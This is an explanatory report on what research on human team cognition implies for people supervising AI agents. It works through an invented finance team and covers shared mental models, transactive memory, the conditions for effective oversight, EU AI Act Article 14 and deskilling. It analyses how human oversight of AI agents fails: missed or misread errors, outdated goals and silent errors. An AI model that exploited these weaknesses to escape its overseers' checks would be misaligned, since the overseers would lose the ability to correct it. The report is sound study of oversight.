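# What research on human team cognition implies for supervising AI agents in mixed teams

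## Team cognition, AI agents and what a supervisor has to do

Team cognition is the knowledge and interaction through which a team perceives, remembers, decides and coordinates. Psychologists and engineers have studied it mostly where mistakes can do serious harm, in military units, cockpits, ships' bridges and hospital teams. They have looked at how members learn what to expect of each other, how they divide up knowledge and pass it on, and how they catch or miss one another's errors. People and AI systems in organisations now depend on each other's work, and somebody has to catch the AI systems' errors too. It is not obvious how much the research on human teams can help that person, because most of it comes from teams made up only of people.

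### Teams, agents and supervisors

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies written with military operations in mind, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and come together for a particular goal. By this definition, several people who report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team, and neither are a soldier and a map. The committee thought an AI system could belong to a team if it takes on a role and its work and that of the other members depend on each other. Membership does not entitle the system to equal authority, and whether to call it a "teammate" remains in dispute.

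An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as databases, e-mail or accounting software, to carry out a task with many steps, and decides the steps itself. Unlike a program that flags duplicate invoices by a fixed rule, an agent might find a mismatch, search the correspondence for an explanation, write to the supplier and correct the record, all without a preset order. A mixed team has at least one person and at least one AI agent who depend on each other's work and share a common task. The supervisor is the person who must notice an agent's errors and can stop or correct them, whatever that person's job title.

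The example from here on is an invented finance team with two people, a payments clerk and a finance manager, and three AI agents. The invoice agent reads incoming invoices and drafts payments. The matching agent compares each draft with the purchase order and flags any that don't match. The payment agent gathers the drafts into a daily batch and sends it to the bank once the manager has approved it. The clerk looks into the flagged drafts and answers suppliers' questions. The clerk and the manager both supervise the agents, although neither was hired as a supervisor.

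### Two views of team cognition

In the traditional view, team cognition is in the members' heads and depends on what each member knows and how that knowledge is spread over the team. This view relies mainly on two concepts. A shared mental model is a set of compatible expectations among members about the task, the tools and each other. A transactive memory system is a team's division of knowledge together with its members' awareness of who knows what. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, distinguishes the two by what members have in common. In a transactive memory system, members need to know how to reach what the others know, but they need not know the same things. The clerk and the manager have a shared mental model of the matching agent if both expect it to miss the same kinds of error. They have a transactive memory system if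 the manager does not know which suppliers have recently changed banks but knows that the clerk does.

Proponents of interactive team cognition place team cognition in the exchange between members. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, which sets out the theory, describes team cognition as an activity that researchers have to measure at the level of the team. One possible measure is how often a piece of critical information passes successfully from one member to another. Josten adds that messages are evidence of team cognition only if their content bears on the task, another member takes it up, and the plan or the understanding of the situation changes as a result, so a large number of messages is not enough. In the finance team, the clerk may know that a supplier has moved to another bank, but the payment can still go to the old account if the news does not reach the manager before the approval.

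On the first view, the remedy is to teach the manager more about the agents. On the second, the interaction view, it is to change what appears on the approval screen and when. The interaction view also has a practical advantage with machines, because a log of messages and handovers can be studied without settling what, if anything, an agent "knows". Team situation awareness means getting the right information about the current situation to the right team member in time. It draws on both views, because the member needs enough knowledge to interpret the information and a person or system has to deliver it.

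### The steps of supervision

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who shaped the study of how people control automated machines, divided the supervisor's role into five parts, in order: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024, *Human control of AI systems*). "Monitoring" is too broad a category for the narrower job of catching errors, because it covers both looking at the right line on the screen and understanding what the line means. Research on situation awareness already separates perceiving a cue, understanding its meaning and projecting what will happen next. Together, these sources suggest five steps for catching errors: expect, notice, understand, decide and intervene.

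Suppose a fraudster poses as a regular supplier and sends an invoice with a new bank account number, and the invoice agent drafts the payment. Supervision can fail at any of the five steps.

| Step | What the supervisor has to do | How it can fail with the false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Expect | Know what correct work looks like and where the agents tend to err | The manager believes that the matching agent checks bank details, when it checks only amounts and order numbers |
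| Notice | See the sign of the error | The new account number is in line 140 of the batch, and the manager skims |
| Understand | Work out what the sign means | The clerk sees the number and takes it for a routine change of bank |
| Decide | Choose to act, at some cost | The manager has doubts, but it is the last day of the month and the supplier is waiting |
| Intervene | Stop or correct the work in time | The manager puts the batch on hold after the payment agent has sent it |

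The company loses the same amount of money in each case, so you can't tell from the loss alone which step failed. Better training on what the matching agent covers would help in the first row but not in the last.

The probabilities of success at each step also multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the supervisor corrects about 59 per cent of errors (0.9 to the fifth power). The weakest step sets an upper limit, so a manager who notices half of the false account numbers will stop at most half of the false payments, however good the hold button is. This limit remains even though real supervision is less orderly, since an unusual account number may send the clerk back to the supplier's file and change what the clerk expects next time.

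*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, describes three sources of uncertainty about AI agents. An agent can change its course of action midway, which makes it harder to know when to intervene. Its explanations can be fluent but poorly grounded, so a supervisor who relies on them may misunderstand what has happened. An update to the model, its instructions or its tools can also change how the agent behaves, sometimes without the user's knowledge, so that expectations formed before the update no longer fit.

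### Conditions for effective oversight

For the finance team, effective oversight means finding and correcting errors, and feeling careful or going through the motions of checking is not enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group that included computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argued that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if four conditions hold.

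*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. *Epistemic access* means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation": what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* means that the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and the job itself can too. On this account, oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles is ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to do what the role requires.

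On the same account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an employer gives the manager ninety seconds for a batch of two hundred payments and no view of the invoices, the approval is probably ineffective, and the manager is not morally responsible for the bad payments that get through. The account comes with a warning not to read this as a statement about legal liability. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. This fits the link between control and responsibility, but the experiment measured how people felt, not how many errors they caught.

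Sterz and colleagues also list circumstances that help or hinder oversight. Time pressure can deprive an overseer of both knowledge and the power to act. Conflicting roles can undermine good intentions. For example, a manager whose performance review depends on paying suppliers promptly has a reason not to check too closely. Accountability can help, but a person who must write a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* applies the same four conditions to interface design and adds that overseers need work they can master and find meaningful.

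The definition's weak point is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say they kept it vague deliberately, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. But this means the finance manager can't use the four conditions to judge whether two minutes per batch is enough, and can only find out by counting the errors caught and missed. An earlier list from a NATO working group, which the National Academies cite, is a little more concrete. For meaningful control, a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, sufficient understanding of the situation, time to engage with the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The list includes time and prediction as separate items, which correspond closely to the last and first of the five steps, respectively.

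### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers can:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
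- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

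The list covers most of the five steps, and Sterz and colleagues found three of their four conditions in it. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little counterpart in the law. They also thought it odd that automation bias is the only psychological hazard listed, since exhaustion, poor motivation and several other biases matter too, and they noted that the list leaves out understanding the system's *input*. That omission would be serious with the false invoice, because the agent's output can agree perfectly with a forged document. Article 14 also goes no further than awareness of automation bias, and sets no rate of errors that an overseer has to catch.

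These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields Annex III covers. In finance, Annex III includes scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for fraud detection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. Paying suppliers' invoices probably falls outside Annex III, so Article 14 is a voluntary checklist for the finance team.

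### From supervisory control to teaming

For decades engineers treated the person in charge of a machine as a supervisor and the machine as a subordinate. The person sets goals from time to time and watches while the computer carries them out in a continuous loop. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank ranked the possible divisions of labour on a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves; at level 6 it notifies the human in time to be stopped; at level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. The scale is still useful for describing the finance team, where the payment agent works at level 5 but a rushed approval can bring it close to level 7. It has been less useful as a guide to design. Tsamados and colleagues report that critics found little empirical validation for it, and that even Sheridan and Verplank themselves came to rely on it less.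 They also describe how the US Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft. An Army investigation found that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and that operators commonly lost track of the air picture.

Human-autonomy teaming developed as an alternative for machines that choose their own actions. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a human wingman. The pilot can verify the one predictable thing the autopilot does, but has to consider whether the drone will help when needed and interpret the threat as the pilot does. Lyons and colleagues concluded that such a team requires a machine that can act on its own, communication, a way to convey the machine's intent, shared mental models, and interdependence.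 Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, urged researchers to focus less on how many agents one person can manage and more on how people and agents can work together.

Tsamados and colleagues favour teaming for AI built on large general-purpose models because people must instruct these systems and check their output throughout the work. Yet they concede that research on teaming has focused mainly on performance and that human control is not central to it. A review of 104 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It found that researchers most often examined performance, followed by trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes. Whether the human caught the machine's errors was not among the leading categories. If the agents are usually right, a team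 can perform well on average even when its supervisor catches almost none of their errors.

The National Academies committee supported teaming people with AI, but judged that a mixed team will outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in good time. The committee also listed open questions, the most basic being whether models of human teams, or of teams of people and animals, suit teams with AI at all. Most of the research concerned teams that worked together for a matter of hours, in one place and with a rigid structure. The committee found very little on how to put together lasting, dispersed teams with enough overlap for one member to cover for another. Researchers also lacked models that could predict which mix of people and machines would work best.

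The committee saw natural language as an obstacle between people and AI, but this is less of a concern now that people direct agents in ordinary sentences. The gap in research on teams over time largely remains, and in 2026 Kargarnovin and colleagues were still calling for studies that follow mixed teams for longer periods and in their real settings. The finance team is the kind they mean, since it does the same work every day for years and its agents may change with any software update.

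## Shared mental models between people and agents

Supervisors notice problems by comparing what they see with what they expect to see when things are going right. Team researchers study such expectations as mental models, a term they took from research on people and machines. In that research, a mental model was the knowledge that lets an operator describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked with military teams, applied the idea to what team members know about their task and each other.

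### Coordination without talk

Cannon-Bowers and Salas observed that expert teams could often coordinate without speaking. In a 1993 chapter with Converse, they explained this by shared mental models. Members who understand the task and the team in compatible ways will interpret an event similarly, so each can foresee what the others will do and need, and act without waiting for a request. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) recounts that the theory originally covered models of the equipment, the task, the members and their interaction, which later researchers merged into a model of the task and a model of the team. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* includes procedures, equipment and work constraints in the task model, and colleagues' characteristics and how they interact in the team model.

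Suppose a supplier phones the clerk at half past three to withdraw an invoice. The clerk knows that the manager approves all unflagged drafts in the batch at four, which is knowledge of the task. The clerk also expects the manager to hold back any draft with a late flag and ask about it afterwards, which is knowledge of the team. So the clerk flags the draft without explaining why, and the manager holds it back. But if the manager believed that a late flag meant only a missing cost code, the manager would approve the draft and the supplier would be paid by mistake.

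It is less clear what it would mean to share a mental model with an AI agent. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, November 2026) distinguishes people's mental models from the representations a machine maintains, and both from whether the actions of people and machines turn out to be compatible. The paper uses "understands" for an agent only to describe its representations and actions. This makes the question easier to study, since the finance manager can compare the payment agent's instructions and log with what the manager expected the agent to do.

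They also point out that the learning is often one-sided, because the person develops a mental model of the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. This affects what a manager can infer from silence. If the clerk says nothing about a draft, the manager can infer that the clerk saw nothing the manager would want to know. An agent with no model of the manager may be silent only because its instructions didn't call for a message.

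### Agreement and accuracy

Two people can share a mental model that is false, so researchers distinguish similarity (how closely the members' models match one another) from accuracy (how closely they match a correct model, usually an expert's). Lim and Klein (2006) examined both in a field study of combat teams. Saner et al. (2009) argue that measures of shared situation awareness also need both.

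*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) breaks the measurement of similarity into three parts. Researchers first draw out what each member knows. They may ask members to rate how strongly each pair of task concepts is connected, sort cards, place actions on a map or fill in a questionnaire. They may then work out how each member organises this knowledge, for example with Pathfinder, a program that turns the pair ratings into a network. Finally, they calculate how far the members' networks or answers overlap. To measure accuracy, they compare each member's network or answers with an expert's instead.

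A simple version for the finance team needs only a list of possible errors. For each error, the clerk and the manager each predict whether the matching agent will flag a draft payment that contains it. Someone then runs test invoices through the agent to see which errors it flags.

| Error in the draft payment | Clerk expects a flag | Manager expects a flag | Agent flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount differs from the purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
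| Purchase order number does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank account number is new | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same invoice has come in twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goods never arrived | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier's name differs from the order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Figure is right but currency is wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Purchase order itself was a mistake | No | No | No |

The clerk and the manager agree about seven of the eight kinds of error the agent might check for, a similarity of 88 per cent. But the clerk is right about only three of the eight (38 per cent) and the manager about four (50 per cent). Four kinds of bad payment can get through because both people wrongly believe the agent checks for them.

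Talking it over would not help much, because the pair would disagree only about currency. If the clerk won that argument, similarity would rise to 100 per cent while the manager's accuracy fell to 38 per cent. The test invoices reveal the other errors. A team that measures only agreement among its members could mistake this pair for a model of good teamwork, and some research questionnaires come close to measuring only agreement. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote one that asks members to rate statements such as "We understand each other".

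### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Meta-analyses of team cognition report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation between teams that is associated with the factor being studied. The figures below are corrected for imperfect measurement, which makes them slightly larger than the raw correlations.

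In their main analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams. Team cognition, which here includes both shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what, correlated at .38 with performance and .43 with teamwork processes such as planning and coordination. The correlation with performance corresponds to about 14 per cent of the differences in performance, but part of that overlaps with the effects of cohesion and teamwork processes. Those two together accounted for 11.6 per cent of the differences, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent.

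Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, nearly doubled the number of studies and found slightly lower correlations, .35 with performance and .38 with processes. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, used 107 studies of 7,778 teams to examine when the relationship is stronger or weaker. They also found an overall correlation of .35, and estimated that the true correlation would fall between .16 and .54 in about 80 per cent of settings. The three analyses share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

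The table gives some of the comparisons from the three analyses.

| Comparison | Correlations with performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models / accurate models | .30 / .34 | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus |
| Performance by subjective judgement / by objective measure | .44 / .31 | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus |
| Shared models in decision-making teams / in action teams, such as combat or sports teams | .40 / .25 | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus |
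| Shared models / knowing who knows what, 2010 | .32 / .44 | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus |
| Shared models / knowing who knows what, 2017 | .39 / .29 | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues |
| Much reliance on outsiders / little | .41 / .32 | Niler and colleagues |
| No clear line of authority / a formal leader | .35 / .28 | Niler and colleagues |
| Members work mostly at the same time / mostly at different times | .36 / .22 | Niler and colleagues |

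Similarity predicted performance almost as well as accuracy did, and their margins of error overlap. This may be because members of trained teams usually agree as a result of learning the same correct procedure. The clerk and the manager have had no such training on the matching agent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

Adding newer studies reversed the comparison between shared models and knowing who knows what. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's specialised and dispersed teams depend more on a common view of the problem. That is possible, but a result that reverses with a larger sample is a poor basis for choosing one kind of training over another. The paper also gives different study counts for each figure in its text and its table.

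Working hours matter more for teams with AI agents. Niler and colleagues found that shared cognition counted least when members worked at different times. They had expected it to count most there, because those members have fewer chances to sort out misunderstandings directly. Only six studies covered such teams, and members who worked at different times often worked in different places, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, an agent that works overnight and leaves a batch for the morning puts the finance team in the group with the fewest studies and the weakest correlation.

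How researchers measure similarity also affects the results. In a separate analysis of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that teams with more similar mental models performed better, whichever measure was used. But similarity correlated with better teamwork processes only when the method captured how members organised their knowledge. The correlation was .31 in studies that used Pathfinder, though this figure comes from three samples, and .05 in studies that did not represent structure. They left out studies that measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from this analysis what happens to teams that agree on something false.

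These correlations don't establish that shared models cause good performance. Teams that do well may stay together, talk more and come to agree, or good training could produce both the agreement and the performance. The correlation was about the same in experiments (.35) as in other studies (.36), which makes it less likely to be an artifact of one research design. But the experiments don't settle the question, because giving some teams a better briefing may improve their skill and confidence as well as their mental models.

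Like much of the research on mixed teams, these studies judged teams by their performance, typically a simulation score, the number of targets destroyed or a superior's rating, and not by the errors they caught. The meta-analyses make it reasonable to expect that shared expectations help people work together, but the case for using shared expectations to catch an AI agent's mistakes needs other support.

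### Knowing where the agent fails

A manager who sees a new account number in line 140 has no reason to question it unless they remember the old one or know that nobody has checked the new one. For supervision, the most useful part of a mental model is therefore the agent's failure boundary, the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

Knowing what an agent does and doesn't check helps most when the supervisor can't review everything. Suppose six payments in a batch of 200 go to new account numbers, one of them a fraudster's, and the manager has time to telephone 20 suppliers. Picking 20 payments at random gives a one in ten chance of including the fraudulent one. A manager who knows that the matching agent ignores bank details needs to make only six calls, while one who believes that it checks them has no reason to call anybody about a new number. Knowing that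 the agent is right 98 per cent of the time would not help the manager decide whom to call, because it doesn't identify which four of the 200 payments are wrong.

In 2019 Bansal and colleagues studied how people's mental models affect the performance of human–AI teams. Lindley and colleagues cite them for the point that explanations can help people form better models of a system's behaviour and errors. The boundary is harder to learn when an agent chooses its own steps, because it may handle two similar invoices differently. An update can also move the boundary and put the table of test invoices out of date.

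Lindley and colleagues describe two broad ways to keep track of what an agent can do, each with a drawback. A written description is easy to inspect but can become outdated. Knowledge from working with the agent stays closer to its actual performance, but is hard for others to see, including people who join later. The clerk may have learned over months that the invoice agent misreads scanned credit notes, but a new manager would not find this in the manual.

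Researchers have no standard way to test such knowledge. In a 2026 review of 88 studies, cited by Lindley and colleagues, Sanchez and colleagues found wide differences in how researchers define and draw out people's mental models of AI, and warned that the questions themselves may influence the answers. Asking for predictions and then running test cases avoids part of this problem, because the agent's output shows who was right, but it covers only the errors somebody thought to list.

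### Stale goals and unread output

Knowing an agent's weak points is not enough if its instructions no longer match what people want. Lindley and colleagues study this problem and introduce the term "coordination continuity" for the extent to which people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. They developed the concept from three settings.

The first was a small, dispersed scientific team working with large-scale biological data. Between March and June 2026 the researchers followed four of its members through interviews, five observed working sessions and selected chat transcripts. The team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use. It also ran "question loops", in which an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time before any analysis began. In one case three members gave three different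 answers to the same question, and until then they had not known they disagreed.

These sessions gave the scientists a common understanding, but much of it never reached the agents. People argued around the keyboard and settled on an answer, but often left their reasoning out of the prompt and the files. There was no guarantee that anyone checked the repository for updates, and the agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it was relevant. Handovers were especially weak, because a colleague who received code written by an agent could see what it did but often not why, even though checking it might require expertise that only that colleague had.

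Researchers studied a seven-person machine-learning research team from February to June 2026 through a workshop, interviews and a follow-up survey. The team relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while differing slightly on the priorities or on what would count as success. They said that agents made this worse by increasing the volume of code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. The agents could not check their output against a shared understanding of the team's intentions.

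This gap is a problem for supervision even if the quality of each piece of work stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent starts drafting three times as many payments, and the clerk and the manager have no more time than before. The share of the work that either of them understands will fall, and so will the share in which they could recognise an error.

The third setting was the researchers' own working environment, the Assembly, which they used from March to October 2026. They wrote their goals and specifications in files that agents consulted first. But the files often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings and in work with the agents. Some goals became outdated, and others were scattered over several files or existed in more than one version. The Assembly also held 186 meeting transcripts, which in principle contained newer thinking, but there was so much material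 that it was hard to tell what an agent was drawing on. Records of people's exchanges with agents did not enter the common store. Lindley and colleagues found that nothing in the Assembly brought outdated goals up to date.

In the finance team, this could happen with an instruction to pay one supplier within five days to earn a discount. If the supplier withdraws the discount in June and nobody changes the file, the agent will go on paying early. Its log will show that it followed its instructions, so a supervisor who compares the payment with the file will find no error unless they know the file is out of date.

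Lindley and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which a team builds a basis for action, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it. They say rebuilding matters most at "consequential moments", when an action depends on a goal or plan whose current status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. They don't recommend stopping for every difference. They propose that systems show whether a goal is still current, record the reasons for important decisions and make clear who has to verify what.

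The evidence for these proposals is limited. The researchers call their cases illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the framework by applying it to new work. Two of the settings were small teams and the third was the researchers' own, so their familiarity with it may have affected the analysis. They used AI tools to help analyze both team studies, though they checked the themes against the original data. All three settings involved knowledge work with software agents, so the findings may not carry over to other fields. Team members reported the gap between output and understanding, but the researchers did not measure it or count the errors it caused. The study shows that these failures can occur in teams that have deliberately set up shared files for their agents, but not how common the failures are.

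### Questions that agents do not ask

People repair many misunderstandings in conversation by asking what a colleague meant, repeating an instruction in their own words or saying that they have understood. Linguists call this grounding, and Lindley and colleagues cite several studies in which language models, which most current agents run on, did too little of it. In 2024 Shaikh and colleagues had models write turns in existing dialogues and found that they produced fewer grounding acts than people did. The models seemed to respond as if mutual understanding had already been established. Studies from 2025 and 2026 by Dombi, Poelitz and their colleagues suggest that the problem has continued. Models can fail to ask clarifying questions and can be inconsistent in stating their assumptions. They may also clear up an ambiguous word but miss a deeper disagreement about the task.

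A supervisor can mistake an agent's fluent answer for understanding. A new clerk told to "hold anything unusual from new suppliers" would probably ask what counts as unusual, and whether an old supplier with a new bank account counts as new. The invoice agent, given the same instruction, may choose an interpretation and carry on. The manager then expects one rule while the agent applies another, and neither the instruction nor the agent's confirmation reveals the difference.

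People also contribute to the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues that found users gave AI models infrequent and poor feedback. If a clerk corrects the same draft every morning without giving the agent feedback, the clerk learns something about the agent, but the agent's instructions don't change.

The evidence that writing more down helps is disappointing so far. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) evaluated context files, which give coding agents standing information about a project, and found that the files made the agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success at tasks. Written instructions are still useful, since an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has given it, but this finding is a reason to doubt that a longer file will by itself bring the agent's behaviour closer to what the supervisor expects.

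The scientific team's question loops are more promising because they expose differences before the agent acts on them. But they take time, and a supervisor who has to answer dozens of questions a day may start to answer without thinking. Lindley and colleagues therefore recommend that agents ask only when the answer would change what happens next. A new bank account number, for example, is worth asking about because the clerk can check it by phone, and the company may never recover a payment to the wrong account.

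## Knowing who knows what, and keeping the skill to check

Asking the clerk about a new account number helps only if the clerk knows, or can find out, which number is right. Whoever asks is relying on the team's transactive memory, the members' divided knowledge and their sense of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed the concept in 1985. Dividing knowledge makes human teams more efficient, but it can leave the supervisor of an AI agent without the knowledge to check the agent's work.

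### How teams divide what they remember

Wegner began with couples and families, and described three stages. In encoding, members learn who looks after which subject. In storage, new information goes to that person. In retrieval, a member who needs it works out whom to ask. For example, when a supplier tells the finance team about a new bank account, the notice goes to the clerk, and the manager later asks him or her about it instead of searching the post.

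Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. Some worked with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex. The researchers assigned each person in some pairs a share of the subjects to remember, such as food for one and history for the other, and gave the remaining pairs no such instruction. All pairs studied together without communicating, and then each person took a memory test alone. Couples remembered more than strangers when they had no instructions, but less than strangers when the researchers assigned the subjects. The couples probably already had a tacit division that the assigned one disrupted. A company that puts an agent in charge of a subject might disrupt its staff's own habits in the same way, though a memory test with dating couples is weak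 evidence about offices.

Diane Liang and colleagues extended the idea to work groups in 1995. Groups that trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members received the same training separately. In 2000 Moreland and Myaskovsky improved performance by telling members how their colleagues ranked on the relevant skills, without any contact between the members. This suggests that people can learn who knows what from a description, which is useful when one of the specialists is an agent.

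The most common questionnaire on transactive memory, by Kyle Lewis, measures three signs of it: specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they believe each other's knowledge is correct) and coordination (they work together smoothly, with little explicit planning). A team can show all three signs and still be wrong, because members may believe knowledge that is incorrect.

### When the specialist is an agent

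Suppose that before the finance team had agents, the clerk typed in every invoice. If the cleaning company billed twice for May, the clerk would probably remember typing the first bill. Now the invoice agent reads the invoices, and the clerk sees only the drafts that the matching agent flags. The matching agent does not flag duplicates, so the finance team pays the cleaning company twice.

In a 2011 study in *Science*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where to find it. They studied computers and the internet, so applying the finding to agents is an inference. If it does apply, the clerk would increasingly remember to ask the invoice agent instead of remembering the information. But if the clerk asks the agent whether an account belongs to a supplier, and the agent answers from a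 forged invoice, the answer will match the draft payment because both come from the same document, and the clerk will feel reassured without having checked the account.

In a human team, a specialist gains credibility each time colleagues use the specialist's knowledge without trouble. Credibility gained this way is a poor guide to reliability when many mistakes are silent errors, meaning errors in finished work that no alarm, failed test or other visible signal reveals. A duplicate payment that nobody notices adds to the agent's good record. The finance team could then score well on all of Lewis's signs: agents and people know different things, people believe the agents, and the batch goes out on time after very little discussion.

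Dividing knowledge among team members conflicts with oversight. In a transactive memory system, it is wasteful for two members to learn the same thing. But a supervisor can catch a specialist's error only if they share some of the specialist's knowledge or have another way to test the result. The overlap needn't be complete. The clerk can phone a supplier on the number in an old contract without remembering any account details. But the clerk must be able to tell a doubtful payment from an ordinary one, and must have at least one source of information other than the agent. The meta-analyses of team cognition didn't measure errors caught, so they don't show how much overlap is enough.

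### Bainbridge's ironies

Overlapping knowledge also takes practice to maintain. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial processes, argued that automation removes the practice its supervisors need. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that people keep by doing the work, which the machine now does. Because operators step in when conditions are abnormal, these rare interventions may demand more skill than the old routine did. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the training operators need. She also considered monitoring itself exhausting.

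She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, while their successors can't. The finance clerk who once typed invoices has this advantage, but a clerk hired next year will not. Experienced people may therefore lose a skill, and beginners may never acquire it. Researchers have now measured both effects in people using AI, although mostly with tools that assist a person rather than agents that carry out a whole task.

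### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

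The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent in 648 unaided examinations. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

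The before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra workload might have contributed to the decline. The biggest falls came at centres that had started with high detection rates, which may partly be a return to normal after a good period. The study also lacks data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, though these were rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical skill loss.

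*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, points the other way. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the two studies' rates in the table are not directly comparable.

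| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

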